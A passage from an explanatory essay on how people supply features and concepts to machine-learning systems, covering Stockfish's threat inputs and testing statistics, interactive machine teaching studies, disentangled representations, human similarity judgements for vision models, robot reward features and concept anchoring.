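The new version averaged 1.0068 points per pair, 0.0068 above an even score. The standard deviation was 0.370, so the average lead was *r* = 0.01832 standard deviations. On the same scale, H₀ corresponds to *r*₀ = −0.00712 and H₁ to *r*₁ = 0.00102. A good approximation to the LLR is

LLR ≈ number of pairs × (*r*₁ − *r*₀) × (*r* − (*r*₀ + *r*₁)/2)

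= 16,832 × 0.00814 × 0.02137 ≈ 2.93

Fishtest recorded this as a pass. The change then passed a second test with longer games, which took 46,896 of them.

A pass of this kind is weak evidence that the engine improved. Under the same approximation, a change with no effect would pass one such test about 90% of the time, and a change that weakened the engine by 0.75 points would pass half the time. Developers accept that risk because the change makes the program smaller or simpler, but a long series of removals could still weaken the engine slightly.

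Changes meant to strengthen the engine are tested against stricter hypotheses. The short test compares a gain of 0 with a gain of 2, and the longer one compares 0.5 with 2.5. A useless change passes the first about 5% of the time and the second about 1%. Stockfish's *Releases* (2026) reports that for version 15 the developers tested nearly 13,000 changes of all kinds and kept 200, while volunteers played roughly a billion games in a year. If 13,000 useless changes went through both of the current tests, about eight would pass. Feature searches on small tables have no comparable protection against useless features, and Hao and colleagues saw most of the gains from such searches disappear on new rows.

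People can still overrule a failed test. In August 2026, a network trained with a different optimisation method failed the short non-regression test after 376,800 games because it ran more slowly. It passed when the developers measured each side's thinking in positions rather than seconds. It also passed tests with very long games and took less time to train, and *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (tony, 2026) records that it became the new default.

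### What the new features gained

Stockfish 18, the first release with threat inputs, gained up to 46 Elo over version 17. The Stockfish team's announcement also describes a heavily refined search and better use of hardware, so only part of that gain can come from the threat inputs. Tests of individual changes are more informative. The Elo differences below are calculated from the win and loss counts in those tests, with the number of games in brackets.

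| Change | Short games | Longer games | Very long games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add threat inputs (November 2025) | +2.0 (63,424) | +3.8 (27,876) | +7.0 (12,458) |
| Remove piece-to-king threats (February 2026) | +2.4 (33,664) | +1.5 (46,896) | |
| Add pawn pushes against pawns (April 2026) | +2.5 (47,520) | +1.4 (123,756) | |

These are rough estimates, and probably too high, because a test that stops on success tends to stop during a lucky run. The threat inputs also came with a newly trained network and minor changes in numerical precision. Still, the inputs seem to account for several Elo, not 46. The gain also depended on hardware. The developers estimated it at about 14 Elo in longer games on ARM processors, which are common in phones and some laptops.

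Threat inputs probably gained least in short games because they take time to compute. *Threat inputs and engine eval stability* (Munn, 2026) quotes a comment by sscg13 that they slow the engine by a fixed amount, which is worthwhile only with a large network. One day after the threat inputs were added, Viren6 (2025) submitted faster code for the same features in *Dev Builds » 20251113-2113*. The faster code gained about 4 Elo in short games, roughly twice what the features themselves had gained at that time limit.

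Later versions pruned and extended the list. SFNNv12 removed all remaining threat inputs that involved kings. According to the release notes, the first layer was by then much smaller than before the threat inputs were added, so the developers could double the size of a later layer. The human-designed inputs apparently supplied some of what learned units used to compute. In the April change shown in the table, anematode (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832*, added a feature for a pawn blocked by another pawn. The original definition of an attack had left this relation out because pawns capture diagonally.

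Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, added *pawn-pair features* and removed redundant threat inputs. The Stockfish team says the pawn pairs made the engine stronger and the removals made the program smaller, but it announced a strength gain only for the whole release, up to 44 Elo over version 18. That gain also includes the effects of a new training process and the removal of a second, smaller network.

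### Why chess suits this method

The need for speed is a large part of why Stockfish uses human-proposed inputs. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish can search more than 500 million positions per second, so its network has to be tiny by current standards. A larger network might learn to detect attacks by itself, but it would leave less time for search.

The choice of inputs can matter a lot in a very small network. In the hobby project *Sable*, shubhxho trained two versions of a network with only 32 hidden units. With piece positions alone, it played 165 Elo worse than the engine's handcrafted evaluation. With 166 extra inputs for concepts such as mobility and passed pawns, it played 35 Elo better. The matches were short (200 and 400 games, with error margins of 69 and 34 Elo), and both sides searched the same number of positions, so the results don't account for the extra time needed to compute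 the new inputs. Widening the hidden layer from 16 to 128 units barely improved the fit to the training scores. But Stockfish's much larger network had beaten Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation in 2020 with little more than piece positions as input.

Chess also has an exact score because its rules decide who wins. A game can take under a minute, so thousands of volunteers' processors can measure differences of one or two Elo. The owner of a bird classifier who wants it to ignore feeders has no such measure unless someone collects photographs of birds without feeders and feeders without birds. The chess score measures only strength, so it can miss bugs. In *Dev Builds » 20260409-1953*, anematode (2026) fixed an indexing bug in the threat inputs that had gone unnoticed from November to April. Training had found useful weights for the faulty features, and the engine had kept passing its tests.

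The network's training scores now come from Leela Chess Zero, an engine with a much larger network that learned chess by playing against itself. Leela's inputs contain far less handcrafted chess knowledge than Stockfish's. Version 14's training data combined positions scored by Leela with others scored by Stockfish, and for version 19 Leela rescored all the hundreds of billions of training positions. This fits Sutton's argument better than the threat inputs alone would suggest, because the evaluations that Stockfish's network imitates come mostly from large-scale learning. The human-designed inputs help a small network reproduce those evaluations quickly.

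## Teaching a model with features as well as labels

Stockfish's developers can test a new input over tens of thousands of games, but a paralegal looking for the documents relevant to one case has no such test and usually no labelled examples. *Interactive machine teaching*, by Ramos, Meek and colleagues, describes how people like this can build a model themselves. The person acts as a teacher, choosing and labelling examples, supplying features and seeing how the model's predictions change.

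Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017) argued for this approach in *Machine Teaching* because they wanted people who know a subject well to be able to train models. They counted tens of millions of such people in the world, but only tens of thousands of machine learning experts. They had in mind problems with plenty of unlabelled data and a definition that exists mainly in somebody's head. Where labelled data are abundant, as in much of computer vision, they thought powerful learning algorithms might be the better strategy.

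### The teaching loop

Suppose a teacher wants a model that finds travel articles in a large collection of news. In the loop that Simard and colleagues propose, she takes these steps:

1. Search the unlabelled articles for one that the model gets wrong, label it and add it to the training set.
2. Retrain the model and check whether it gets every training example right.
3. If it does, go back to searching, or stop if the model is good enough.
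4. If it doesn't, look for a wrong label and correct it.
5. If all the labels are right, add or edit a feature and retrain.

A feature is often a list of words, and its value is the number of times those words occur in an article. When the model is a simple linear classifier, these features make up its whole representation.

A feature can also be the output of another small model. Simard and colleagues give the example of a teacher collecting web pages about gardening. She first counts botanical gardens as gardening and later changes her mind, so she has to relabel every page about them. If she had taught "botanical gardens" as a separate concept, she would only need to change how it relates to "gardening".

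They also argue that features chosen by a teacher are "immune to over-training" because she judges them by their meaning. A teacher who wants to find recipes will prefer the word "recipe" to the word "the", even if "the" gives better results on the training set. But this prevents over-training only if she ignores the training set. The loop prompts her for a feature exactly when the model gets a training example wrong, so she may well choose one that fixes that example and does little for others.

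### Adding a feature only when the examples require it

Meek, Simard and Zhu (2016), in *Analysis of a Design Pattern for Teaching with Features and Labels*, call the rule in the last step *error-driven featuring*. The teacher adds a feature only when the current ones can't separate the labelled examples. Three articles are enough to show how it works:

| Article | Country names | Hotel words | Travel? |
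|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0 | 0 | No |
| Guide to the Alps | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Report on a summit held in a hotel | 8 | 5 | No |

The model starts with no features, so it predicts the same label for every article. The teacher gives the recipe and the guide different labels, which the model can't match, so she adds a count of country names as a feature. The linear classifier in this analysis puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side, so it now predicts "travel" for any article with more than 1.5 country names.

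She then finds the summit report, which the model wrongly calls a travel article. After she labels it, no threshold on country names can fit all three articles, because the travel article lies between the other two. She therefore adds hotel words. These would not be enough by themselves, since the guide lies in the middle on that count too, but the two features together work:

score = 8 × hotel words − 5 × country names

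The recipe scores 0, the guide 17 and the summit report 0, so the classifier puts the boundary at 8.5.

Meek and colleagues measure effort by counting features and labels. If *d* features are sufficient for a linear classifier, a perfect teacher who may add them at any time needs at most *d* + 1 labels. Under the error-driven rule, she may also need examples to show that smaller sets of features fail, and *k* + 2 examples are always enough to show this for a set of *k* features. The last set that fails has *d* − 1 features, so *d* + 1 examples rule it out, along with all the smaller sets she tried before it. She then needs at most *d* + 1 labels to teach the final boundary, which makes 2(*d* + 1) in total. With two features, the limit rises from three labels to six.

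The rule can therefore double the worst-case amount of labelling, and a perfect teacher would gain nothing from it. Meek and colleagues intend it for teachers who sometimes choose poor features, or who more easily think of good ones while looking at examples that contradict each other. The harm from a poor feature depends on the model. With a linear classifier, each extra feature raises the limit by one label. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, has no such limit, because one irrelevant feature can change which examples count as similar throughout the collection.

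These results assume a teacher who knows the right answer for every article and exactly how the model learns. They don't estimate how much time the rule would save a real person. A perfect fit to the training examples also doesn't show that the features are good. With *d* features, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels on *d* + 1 examples, so 20 meaningless features could be enough to fit 21 articles perfectly.

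A contradiction may also come from a wrong label. Meek (2016), in *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*, proves that software can't in general tell a wrong label from a missing feature. For example, if two articles have the same feature values but different labels, either could be the cause. He suggests showing the teacher the smallest set of examples that contradict each other. For a linear classifier with 20 features, this set never has more than 22 examples, however many she has labelled.

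Other theoretical work allows for imperfect teachers. In *discriminative feature feedback*, the teacher corrects a wrong prediction and names a feature that distinguishes the example from those the model confused it with. According to *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025), Dasgupta and colleagues proved in 2018 that the learner's mistakes are limited if the teacher always follows the protocol, and Dasgupta and Sabato introduced a version in 2020 for teachers who sometimes break it.

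### Defining a concept by marking its inputs

A teacher can also use features to define the concepts inside a model. Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, developed a method for tables with hundreds of columns, such as medical records that count each patient's diagnoses and prescriptions. Doctors think about conditions such as anxiety, while the table has separate codes for "generalized anxiety" and the drug lorazepam. The user marks which codes belong to each condition, which avoids having to read patients' records to label them.

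Each concept is a list of codes. It has the value 1 if any code on its list appears in the patient's record, and 0 otherwise. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, then makes the prediction from the concepts alone:

probability = σ(*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *b*)

The user starts each list with one code, and the software proposes others. It first finds the 5% of unexamined codes that would most improve the prediction. It then picks the one the user seems most likely to accept, based on how often it appears in the same records as codes the user has already accepted or rejected. The user accepts or rejects the code, and the software refits the regression after each acceptance. The user can refuse to put "other insomnia" under "anxiety" even if doing so would improve the prediction, and so has direct control over what this part of the representation means.

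Lage and Doshi-Velez tested the method on restaurant reviews and psychiatric records. For the reviews, the model predicted good or bad ratings from words. For the records, it predicted whether a patient would receive a certain type of drug. Each concept got ten proposals. Half the cases in each dataset were positive, so guessing would give 50% accuracy on the final prediction.

| Method | Restaurants: concepts | Restaurants: rating | Patients: concepts | Patients: drug |
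|---|---|---|---|---|
| User marks inputs | 70.7% | 78.0% | 77.8% | 60.6% |
| User labels examples | 61.2% | 75.3% | 59.8% | 58.1% |
| User guides a topic model | 59.6% | 81.1% | 64.8% | 61.1% |
| Random forest without concepts | | 93.5% | | 67.0% |

Marking inputs produced the most accurate concepts by a wide margin, but the resulting model predicted less well than an unrestricted one, especially for restaurants. The software's proposals also helped. For some concepts in the patient data, a simulated user who added correct codes at random needed about 50 codes to predict as well as the method did with ten proposals.

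The experiments used a simulated user, which accepted every input on a list that the researchers had written and rejected all others. The true concepts were therefore lists of inputs, which is the form this method learns, and the simulated user never made a mistake. Lage and Doshi-Velez do not establish how accurately real people would answer.

### Results with people who are not experts

Real people gave useful answers in an earlier study of text. For *End-User Feature Labeling* (2011), Wong, Oberst and colleagues recruited 43 people, excluding computer science students and anyone with a background in machine learning. Each had twelve minutes to read 24 messages, already labelled by topic, from online discussion groups about computers, items for sale, medicine and space. The participants highlighted any text they thought would help a computer recognise the topic, and marked about 32 features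 each.

The researchers' method classifies a new message by fitting a small model in which similar training messages count for more. The highlights change which messages count as similar, which influences the prediction but doesn't determine it. If a participant has marked "hard disk" as a sign of computers, a new message containing "hard disk" is treated as more similar to the training messages about computers and less similar to the rest.

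Wong and colleagues measured performance by F1, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. A perfect model scores 1. Adding the participants' features to the method raised F1 significantly. The gain was smaller than in a test with ideal features, which software chose using the labels of the whole collection. Ten ideal features per topic raised F1 from 0.652 to 0.777. Wong and colleagues did not test whether the participants could have achieved as much by labelling more messages for twelve minutes instead, although they cite earlier work in which marking a feature took about a fifth as long as labelling a document.

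About 40% of the participants' features were new to the model, including phrases such as "space shuttle" and combinations such as "for sale" with a dollar sign. The participants also avoided some features that software would choose. The best single word for recognising messages about medicine was "writes", probably because it introduced quotations from earlier messages. No participant chose it. The word has nothing to do with medicine, so leaving it out may have reduced accuracy on this collection while making the model more useful elsewhere.

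In *Using Expert Patterns in Assisted Interactive Machine Learning*, Wall, Ghorashi and Ramos tested the whole loop, in which people also had to find and label their own examples. They asked 24 novices and three experienced teachers to build a classifier for travel articles from a collection of 90,000 documents in 45 minutes. The novices had watched about 15 minutes of training videos and passed a quiz. Some also received tips based on how experts work, such as looking for likely errors or testing a new feature. A researcher watching their screens sent these tips according to fixed rules.

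| Group | Median F1 |
|---|---|
| Experts | 0.29 |
| Novices with tips | 0.24 |
| Novices without tips | 0.22 |

Wall and colleagues conclude that novices came close to experts, but the comparison is weak because it included only three experts and no statistical test against them. The two groups of novices did not differ significantly. All the scores were also low. A model that finds 29% of the travel articles, and is right in 29% of its positive predictions, would have an F1 of 0.29. Novices could work through the loop after very little training, but the study does not show that anyone can build a good classifier with it in 45 minutes.

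Participants who created more features tended to have worse models (r = −0.47). Wall and colleagues think these models probably overfitted, matching the labelled articles too closely to work well on others. People with poor models may also have kept adding features to try to fix them.

### When people's choices did not help

Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, looked for overfitting directly. Their participants decided which words a model should use to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. For each word, the screen showed some examples and the model's scores with and without that word.

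In one study, 100 crowdworkers judged 56 words. The researchers made up the scores instead of using a model, which let them pair words with scores that contradicted common sense. For example, they told the crowdworkers that using "amazing" would lower the score from 94 to 52. How emotional a word was influenced the crowdworkers' decisions about three times as strongly as the score did.

The other study used a real model and 25 people who had taken a machine learning course or built models before. Each started with a random forest trained on 400 reviews, with about 6,460 words and phrases as features. They saw the 56 most informative features and removed about 28 on average. After each removal, the software retrained the model and scored it again on 100 *development* reviews. The researchers kept another 2,500 reviews for a final test.

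| Reviews used for scoring | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 development reviews | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| 2,500 test reviews | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The participants saw their models improve, but the improvement did not carry over to new reviews. The small fall on the test reviews could be due to chance (p = 0.23), so the study found no reliable effect in either direction.

The size of the development set explains much of this. If a model is right 77% of the time, its measured accuracy on 100 reviews will typically be off by about four percentage points by chance. On 2,500 reviews, the typical error is below one point. A single word typically changed the score that participants saw by 0.04 to 0.05, although removing one feature out of thousands can rarely matter that much. Keeping the changes that raise such a score therefore overfits the model to those 100 reviews, much as feature searches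 on small tables overfit their validation rows.

Overfitting to the score may not be the full explanation, because the participants did not follow it closely. Of the 28 words that a typical participant removed, the score favoured removing about 14, compared with about 13 if the words had been chosen at random. Wu and colleagues describe the effect of people's choices as largely random.

They also ran 97,200 simulations with different datasets, models and rules for choosing features, some of them fitted to the practitioners' decisions. On average, the feature choices brought no reliable benefit, helping slightly with samples of 500 documents and hurting slightly with samples of 5,000. This fits the better results in the study by Wong and colleagues, where the model had only 24 training messages and people could add phrases it lacked. The film reviewers' model had 400 examples, and the reviewers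 could only remove words.

Wu and colleagues limit their claim to choosing low-level features for classifying text, and say they don't consider interactive machine learning a failure. Their participants worked on an artificial task, received no explanation of how the model used each word, and could not create new kinds of features. The software also applied every choice in full. Treating people's choices as uncertain evidence might work better.

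People did worse than simple software in a task with less familiar features. In *Supporting Feature Engineering in End-User Machine Learning*, McCallum and Fiebrink (2019) gave 17 students and staff at their university 20 minutes to build a model that recognised five gestures made with a phone. Participants could choose from 202 features computed from the phone's motion sensors, each with a description, a diagram and a live graph. They then recorded a separate set of gestures to test the model.

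Models trained on the features participants chose were significantly less accurate than models trained on all 202 features. They were also less accurate than models trained on features that software selected in about a minute by *information gain*, a measure of how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the label. Participants chose small sets and mostly kept to features they already understood, such as averages. Ten of the 17 were still satisfied with their model, and five more were satisfied with how it handled some of the gestures.

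A slower automated program also did poorly, though. It repeatedly added features, kept those that improved accuracy on held-back parts of the training data, and took more than 16 minutes on average. Experts had designed all 202 features beforehand, so the study compares ways of selecting features and doesn't test whether people can think of useful new ones.

### Language models in the loop

Most of these systems let a teacher express only a few things, such as a label, a list of words or a choice from a menu. The restriction is worse for images, because no list of words can pick out the yellow beaks in a set of photographs. Sultanum, Ghorashi and colleagues (2020) note in *A Teaching Language for Building Object Detection Models* that people who train object detectors can often supply only labels.

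A teacher could give a language model an explanation in ordinary sentences. *Talking Back* (2025) proposes that users explain what is wrong with a system's decision, or with the system's explanation of it, and introduce concepts missing from its inputs. A doctor might mention a pattern in a heart trace that no column in the table describes. The travel teacher could write "gives advice to someone planning a trip" instead of listing hotel words. This would remove much of the work of writing features, but she would have to check that the model applied the sentence as she meant it.

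Language models can also take over some of the labelling. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes a system by Wang and colleagues in which a language model labels examples and explains its labels, a second component estimates the labels' quality, and people redo the doubtful ones. Another tool, PaTAT, derives readable rules from the labels a person has given to pieces of text. With such tools, people spend their time on difficult cases and checking rules.

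*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* proposes a workflow in which a user who finds a bad answer explains why it is bad. The explanation leads to new test cases and a change in the *prompt*, the written instructions for the language model. This closely resembles the loop of finding an error and adding a feature, except that the correction is a sentence in the prompt and the model's weights stay the same. The risk of overfitting is also similar. If a user keeps revising the prompt until it passes the collected cases, those cases have the same role as the 100 development reviews in the film study, and the user needs fresh cases to test whether the revisions work more widely.

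## Fixing what a network encodes with a small amount of human supervision

A teacher who defines a feature by listing hotel words decides exactly what it measures. A network trained on photographs learns its own features, and the photographs may not determine which features it learns. Two networks can fit the data equally well but represent the same birds differently. Anyone who wants a particular representation then has to supply more information, perhaps a few labels or simple comparisons.

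### Two codes for the same birds

Suppose two hidden factors generate photographs of birds, size and blueness. Each is a number with an average of 0, independent of the other, and follows the standard bell curve. One network represents a bird by these two numbers, (*z*₁, *z*₂). Another network represents it by a rotated version:

*u*₁ = 0.6*z*₁ + 0.8*z*₂

*u*₂ = −0.8*z*₁ + 0.6*z*₂

A large, fairly blue bird is at (2, 1) in the first code and (2, −1) in the second. If its blueness rises from 1 to 2, only one number changes in the first code, but both change in the second, to (2.8, −0.4). So neither number in the second code measures blueness alone.

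The photographs can't show which code is better. The rotation loses no information, so the second network can rebuild every photograph as accurately as the first. Its two numbers are also independent and follow the same bell curve, because the probability of a point in this distribution depends only on its distance from the centre, which rotation doesn't change. A training objective based on accurate reconstruction and independent numbers therefore gives both networks the same score.

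A representation is *disentangled* if a change in one underlying factor changes only one number in it. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee such a representation from the data alone when there are at least two factors and they are statistically independent. Such factors can always be mixed in infinitely many ways that make every new number depend on every factor but leave the overall distribution unchanged. The proof also covers distributions that a simple rotation would alter, such as uniform ones. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors but did not prove it.

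A probe could still recover blueness from the rotated code, as 0.8*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂, but it would need labelled photographs, which the theorem excludes.

The theorem allows a method to succeed on particular data if its built-in preferences (its *inductive biases*) happen to match how the data arose. Locatello and colleagues looked for such success by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. Random starting values and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to identify the good models without labels. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of disentanglement don't always agree. The researchers also found no evidence that disentangled models needed fewer examples to learn later tasks, so disentanglement may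 be more useful for controlling a model than for making it accurate.

### What a hundred labels can do

A few labels can solve much of this problem, at least on simple images. For *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained over 52,000 models on four datasets, with either 100 or 1,000 labelled images. Each label consisted of the values of the underlying factors, such as an object's shape and position. A hundred labels covered 0.01% to 0.5% of a dataset.

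The researchers used the labels in two ways:

- **Selection:** They trained groups of 36 models without labels, varying the settings and random starting values, and used the labelled images to choose the best. Two of the three scores they tried usually ranked the models much as a large test set did, even with 100 labels.
- **Training:** They added a term to the loss that penalised wrong factor values on the labelled images. Even with 100 labels, this produced better disentanglement than selection alone, and better results on later tasks.

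Rough labels were often good enough. Selection worked almost as well when the researchers grouped each factor's values into at most five levels, or gave each value a 10% chance of being random. Labelling only two of the factors hurt selection more. Locatello and colleagues therefore recommend labelling many factors coarsely rather than a few precisely.

The labels in these experiments came from the datasets' known factors, not from people, and the researchers simulated human imprecision using the rules above. Real people's mistakes may be less evenly spread.

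### Learning from the odd one out

People can often judge that two things are alike without being able to name or measure what they share. Psychologists study such judgements by showing people three images and asking them to pick the odd one out, which leaves the other two as the most similar pair. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) used these answers to change the representations of vision models.

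They measured the similarity *s* of two images by multiplying their representations number by number and adding up the results. For images a, b and c, the model's probability that a and b belong together is

exp(*s*_ab) / [exp(*s*_ab) + exp(*s*_ac) + exp(*s*_bc)]

In the simplest version of the method, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability for the pair that the person left together.

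In one standard model, lizards lay close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Suppose such a model compares a lizard, a fern and a jay, and a person picks the fern as the odd one out:

| Pair | Similarity | Model's probability | Effect of training on similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard and fern | 2 | 0.67 | Falls |
| Lizard and jay | 1 | 0.24 | Rises |
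| Fern and jay | 0 | 0.09 | Falls slightly |

The loss is about 1.4, and gradient descent reduces it by moving the lizard towards the jay and away from the fern. The person never has to mention animals. The owner of the bird classifier could perhaps use the same method to make it rely less on feeders, by showing people a jay at a feeder, a jay in a tree and a sparrow at a feeder. If people pick the sparrow as the odd one out, training moves the two jays closer together despite their different backgrounds.

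The human data came from the existing THINGS collection, in which 12,340 people gave 4.7 million answers about 1,854 images, each of a different kind of object. This is a lot of human work, about 380 answers per person, but it covers less than 0.5% of the roughly one billion possible sets of three images.

Muttenthaler and colleagues used the answers to build a *teacher model*. They started from SigLIP, a large network trained on images with captions, which represents each image as 1,152 numbers. They trained a single linear transformation of these numbers, *x*′ = *Wx* + *b*, with a penalty that helped neighbouring images stay neighbours. Because people disagree, they first fitted a statistical model to estimate how likely people are to choose each pair, then trained the transformation to match these probabilities instead of individual answers.

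The teacher picked the same odd one out as people did in 61.7% of test cases. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' 2024 preprint, SigLIP scored 44.2% before the transformation. Random guessing would get 33.3%, and disagreement between people limits any model to about 66.7%.

The teacher then labelled far more images than people had. The researchers used its representations to sort the 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet into 500 clusters. They drew 10 million sets of three images, two from one cluster and one from another, and the teacher produced a probability for each pair in a set. Collecting an answer for every set from people would have taken about 26,000 participants giving 380 answers each. The researchers then trained several other vision models, the *students*, to match the teacher's probabilities, while penalising large changes to the students' weights.

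### How much the students improved

To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new judgements from 473 people. For images of broadly different things, the students' answers matched the majority's 36–57% of the time before training and 66–69% afterwards. An individual person's answers matched the majority of the others 62% of the time, so the trained students predicted the majority better than a typical person did. For finer distinctions within one category, most students improved from 46–58% to roughly 59–63%, a little below the 66% for people.

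The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. Before training, the students' uncertainty on the broad comparisons was almost unrelated to how long people took to answer, but afterwards the correlation was about 0.5.

Accuracy on ordinary tasks also improved. When the students learned new classes from one labelled example each, results improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Every student improved on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that models tend to misclassify, with gains of up to 9.5 percentage points. This is more encouraging than the result from Lage and Doshi-Velez, whose models predicted less well when restricted to user-defined concepts.

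The human answers may not explain all of the gain in accuracy, because the students also learned from SigLIP, a large and capable network. Comparing students before and after training can't separate the two influences. The evidence on similarity is clearer, because in a further study of cases where an aligned model and an unaligned baseline disagreed, every participant agreed more with the aligned model.

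### What a fitted teacher loses

The 10 million generated labels contain no human information beyond the original 4.7 million answers. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that generating more labels did not further improve performance on later tasks. The teacher also extrapolates from 1,854 images to more than a million, and nobody checks each label. Other people's answers tend to cancel out one person's mistake, but if the teacher mislabels a kind of image, it repeats the error whenever such images appear, and the students learn it.

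The teacher also influences the questions, because each set of three images contains two from one of the teacher's clusters. The students therefore mostly practise distinctions that the teacher already makes. A person might have noticed if a cluster made no sense.

The teacher also can't represent disagreement between groups of people. It can represent that 60% of people would pair a duck with a swan and 40% with a roast chicken, but not that birdwatchers choose the swan and cooks choose the chicken. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human representations may vary between individuals and cultures, that their models ignore the context of a judgement, and that human judgements contain flaws a technical system may do better not to copy.

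These losses matter less when researchers test the students against people's answers, as they did here. The 473 participants' answers did not come from the teacher, so the students could not score well just by copying its mistakes.

### Teaching features to a robot

A few people may be able to provide enough supervision for a single task. Suppose someone shows a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee around a laptop. The robot has to learn a *reward function*, which scores possible movements, but one demonstration isn't enough to determine whether the person cares about avoiding the laptop, keeping the cup upright or moving in curves.

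*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) proposed teaching the missing feature separately, with *feature traces*. To teach "above the laptop", a person places the arm over the laptop and moves it away, so that the feature decreases along the whole path. A network φ then learns to give each earlier position *s* a higher value than each later position *s*′, by minimising

−log [exp(φ(*s*)) / (exp(φ(*s*)) + exp(φ(*s*′)))]

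A second term encourages all traces to start at the same high value and end at the same low one. A trace with 31 recorded positions provides 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs for comparison, and the person never has to give a number.

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) asked 12 people, all with technical backgrounds, to teach three features to a simulated robot arm. Each person gave ten traces per feature. The learned features were far closer to the intended ones than an untrained network's features were. They were also not significantly worse than features taught by experts, although a study this small could easily miss a difference.

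The value of these features depended on how much the robot already knew. When only one feature was missing, adding a participant's version of it produced a more accurate reward function than learning directly from demonstrations. When the robot had to build the whole reward from participants' features, these features gave no reliable advantage. The comparison favoured the demonstrations because experts had given them on a physical robot, while the participants dragged a simulated arm with a mouse.

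A person has to know which feature to teach before giving a trace. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, tried to avoid this by showing people three movements of the arm and asking which two were most similar. If a person pairs A with B and leaves out C, the loss is

max(*d*(A, B) − *d*(A, C) + α, 0) + max(*d*(B, A) − *d*(B, C) + α, 0)

where *d* is the squared distance between two representations. The loss reaches zero once C is farther from both A and B than they are from each other, by at least the margin α.

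Ten people, most of them with technical backgrounds, each answered 100 of these questions. The representation trained on their answers was twice as predictive as an untrained network's of the relevant features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. The untrained network had been the best realistic alternative in the simulations. The trained representation also helped the robot predict which movements people preferred (p = 0.025), even for a person whose similarity answers the researchers had left out of training (p = 0.043).

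The benefit was much smaller than with simulated users. Some participants found the movements hard to judge on a flat screen, and some struggled to weigh one feature against the other. The researchers had also told everyone which two features mattered, so the study doesn't show that similarity questions can uncover features nobody has named.

Similarity answers also leave the rotation problem unsolved. Rotating a representation changes none of its distances, so the rotated version fits the answers just as well as the original. The answers can therefore show which movements belong close together but not which number measures height. Bobu and colleagues saw signs that their learned representation had mixed the two features. A feature trace avoids this problem because it trains one output to follow one property.

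### Pinning a concept to a fixed position

In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) decide before training where a few chosen concepts should lie, so those concepts are not free to rotate. The network organises everything else by itself. Their method needs only a few labels, whereas a fully labelled concept layer would need labels for every example.

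They tested it on small autoencoders that compress a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue, into four or five numbers and then reconstruct it. The network scales these numbers so that their squares add up to 1. In the four-number version, the researchers assigned "red" to the direction *v* = (1, 0, 0, 0) and added a term to the loss for each example labelled red:

anchor loss = 1 − *z* · *v*

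A red example at (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) has an anchor loss of 0.4, and one at (1, 0, 0, 0) has a loss of 0. Rotating the whole representation would move red away from its position and raise the loss. Another loss term pushes apart examples that point in almost the same direction, so that different colours don't crowd together.

About 83 of the 96,064 training samples (0.09%) had a red label. The method may need a higher percentage on other data, because these samples repeat only 512 different colours, about 188 times each. Pure red alone would receive around 15 of the labels. A formula, rather than a person, assigned the labels. It gave pure red a label 8% of the time and other colours less often, the less red they were.

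Because the researchers knew where red was, they could remove it without searching for it. They tried two ways, and measured how much the reconstruction error rose for different colours:

| Change to the network | Red | Cyan | Lime and purple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the red direction while the network runs | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Set the weights for red's dimension to zero | +0.33 | +0.34 | 0.00 |
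| Same, after training that kept other colours out of that dimension | +0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Red would have an error of 0.25 if the network output medium grey instead. Deleting the weights also destroyed the network's output for cyan, the opposite of red, because the anchor had attracted red to its dimension without keeping other colors out. To keep them out, the researchers had to push all samples away from that dimension early in training and then attract the red ones back.

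The figures come from models chosen, out of 60 training runs per experiment, for how selectively they removed red. All 60 runs put red in the intended place, but deletion was less consistent across runs than subtraction. Fraser and Wielopolski also had to adjust the strength of each loss term by hand during training, and found no fixed settings that worked.

They have not tested the method on a language model, where a concept such as deception has no formula and people may disagree about which passages contain it. They suggest models the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as a longer-term test. It is unknown how many labels a more complex concept would need, or how many concepts the method could anchor in a network before the network's performance suffered.

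## How a concept bottleneck lets people change a prediction

Fraser and Wielopolski fixed the position of one colour and let the network learn the positions of the others. A *concept bottleneck model* gives every concept on a list its own unit in one layer, and computes its prediction entirely from that layer's output.

### From photograph to concepts to label

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) build the model from two functions. A network *g* turns the input *x* into a list of concept values *c*, and a smaller model *f* predicts the label *y* from that list. A designer can convert almost any network by giving one layer one unit per concept and adding a loss term that penalises wrong concept values.

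Suppose *f* decides whether a bird is a blue jay from three concepts:

probability = σ(2 × blue plumage + 4 × crest + 2 × black collar − 5)

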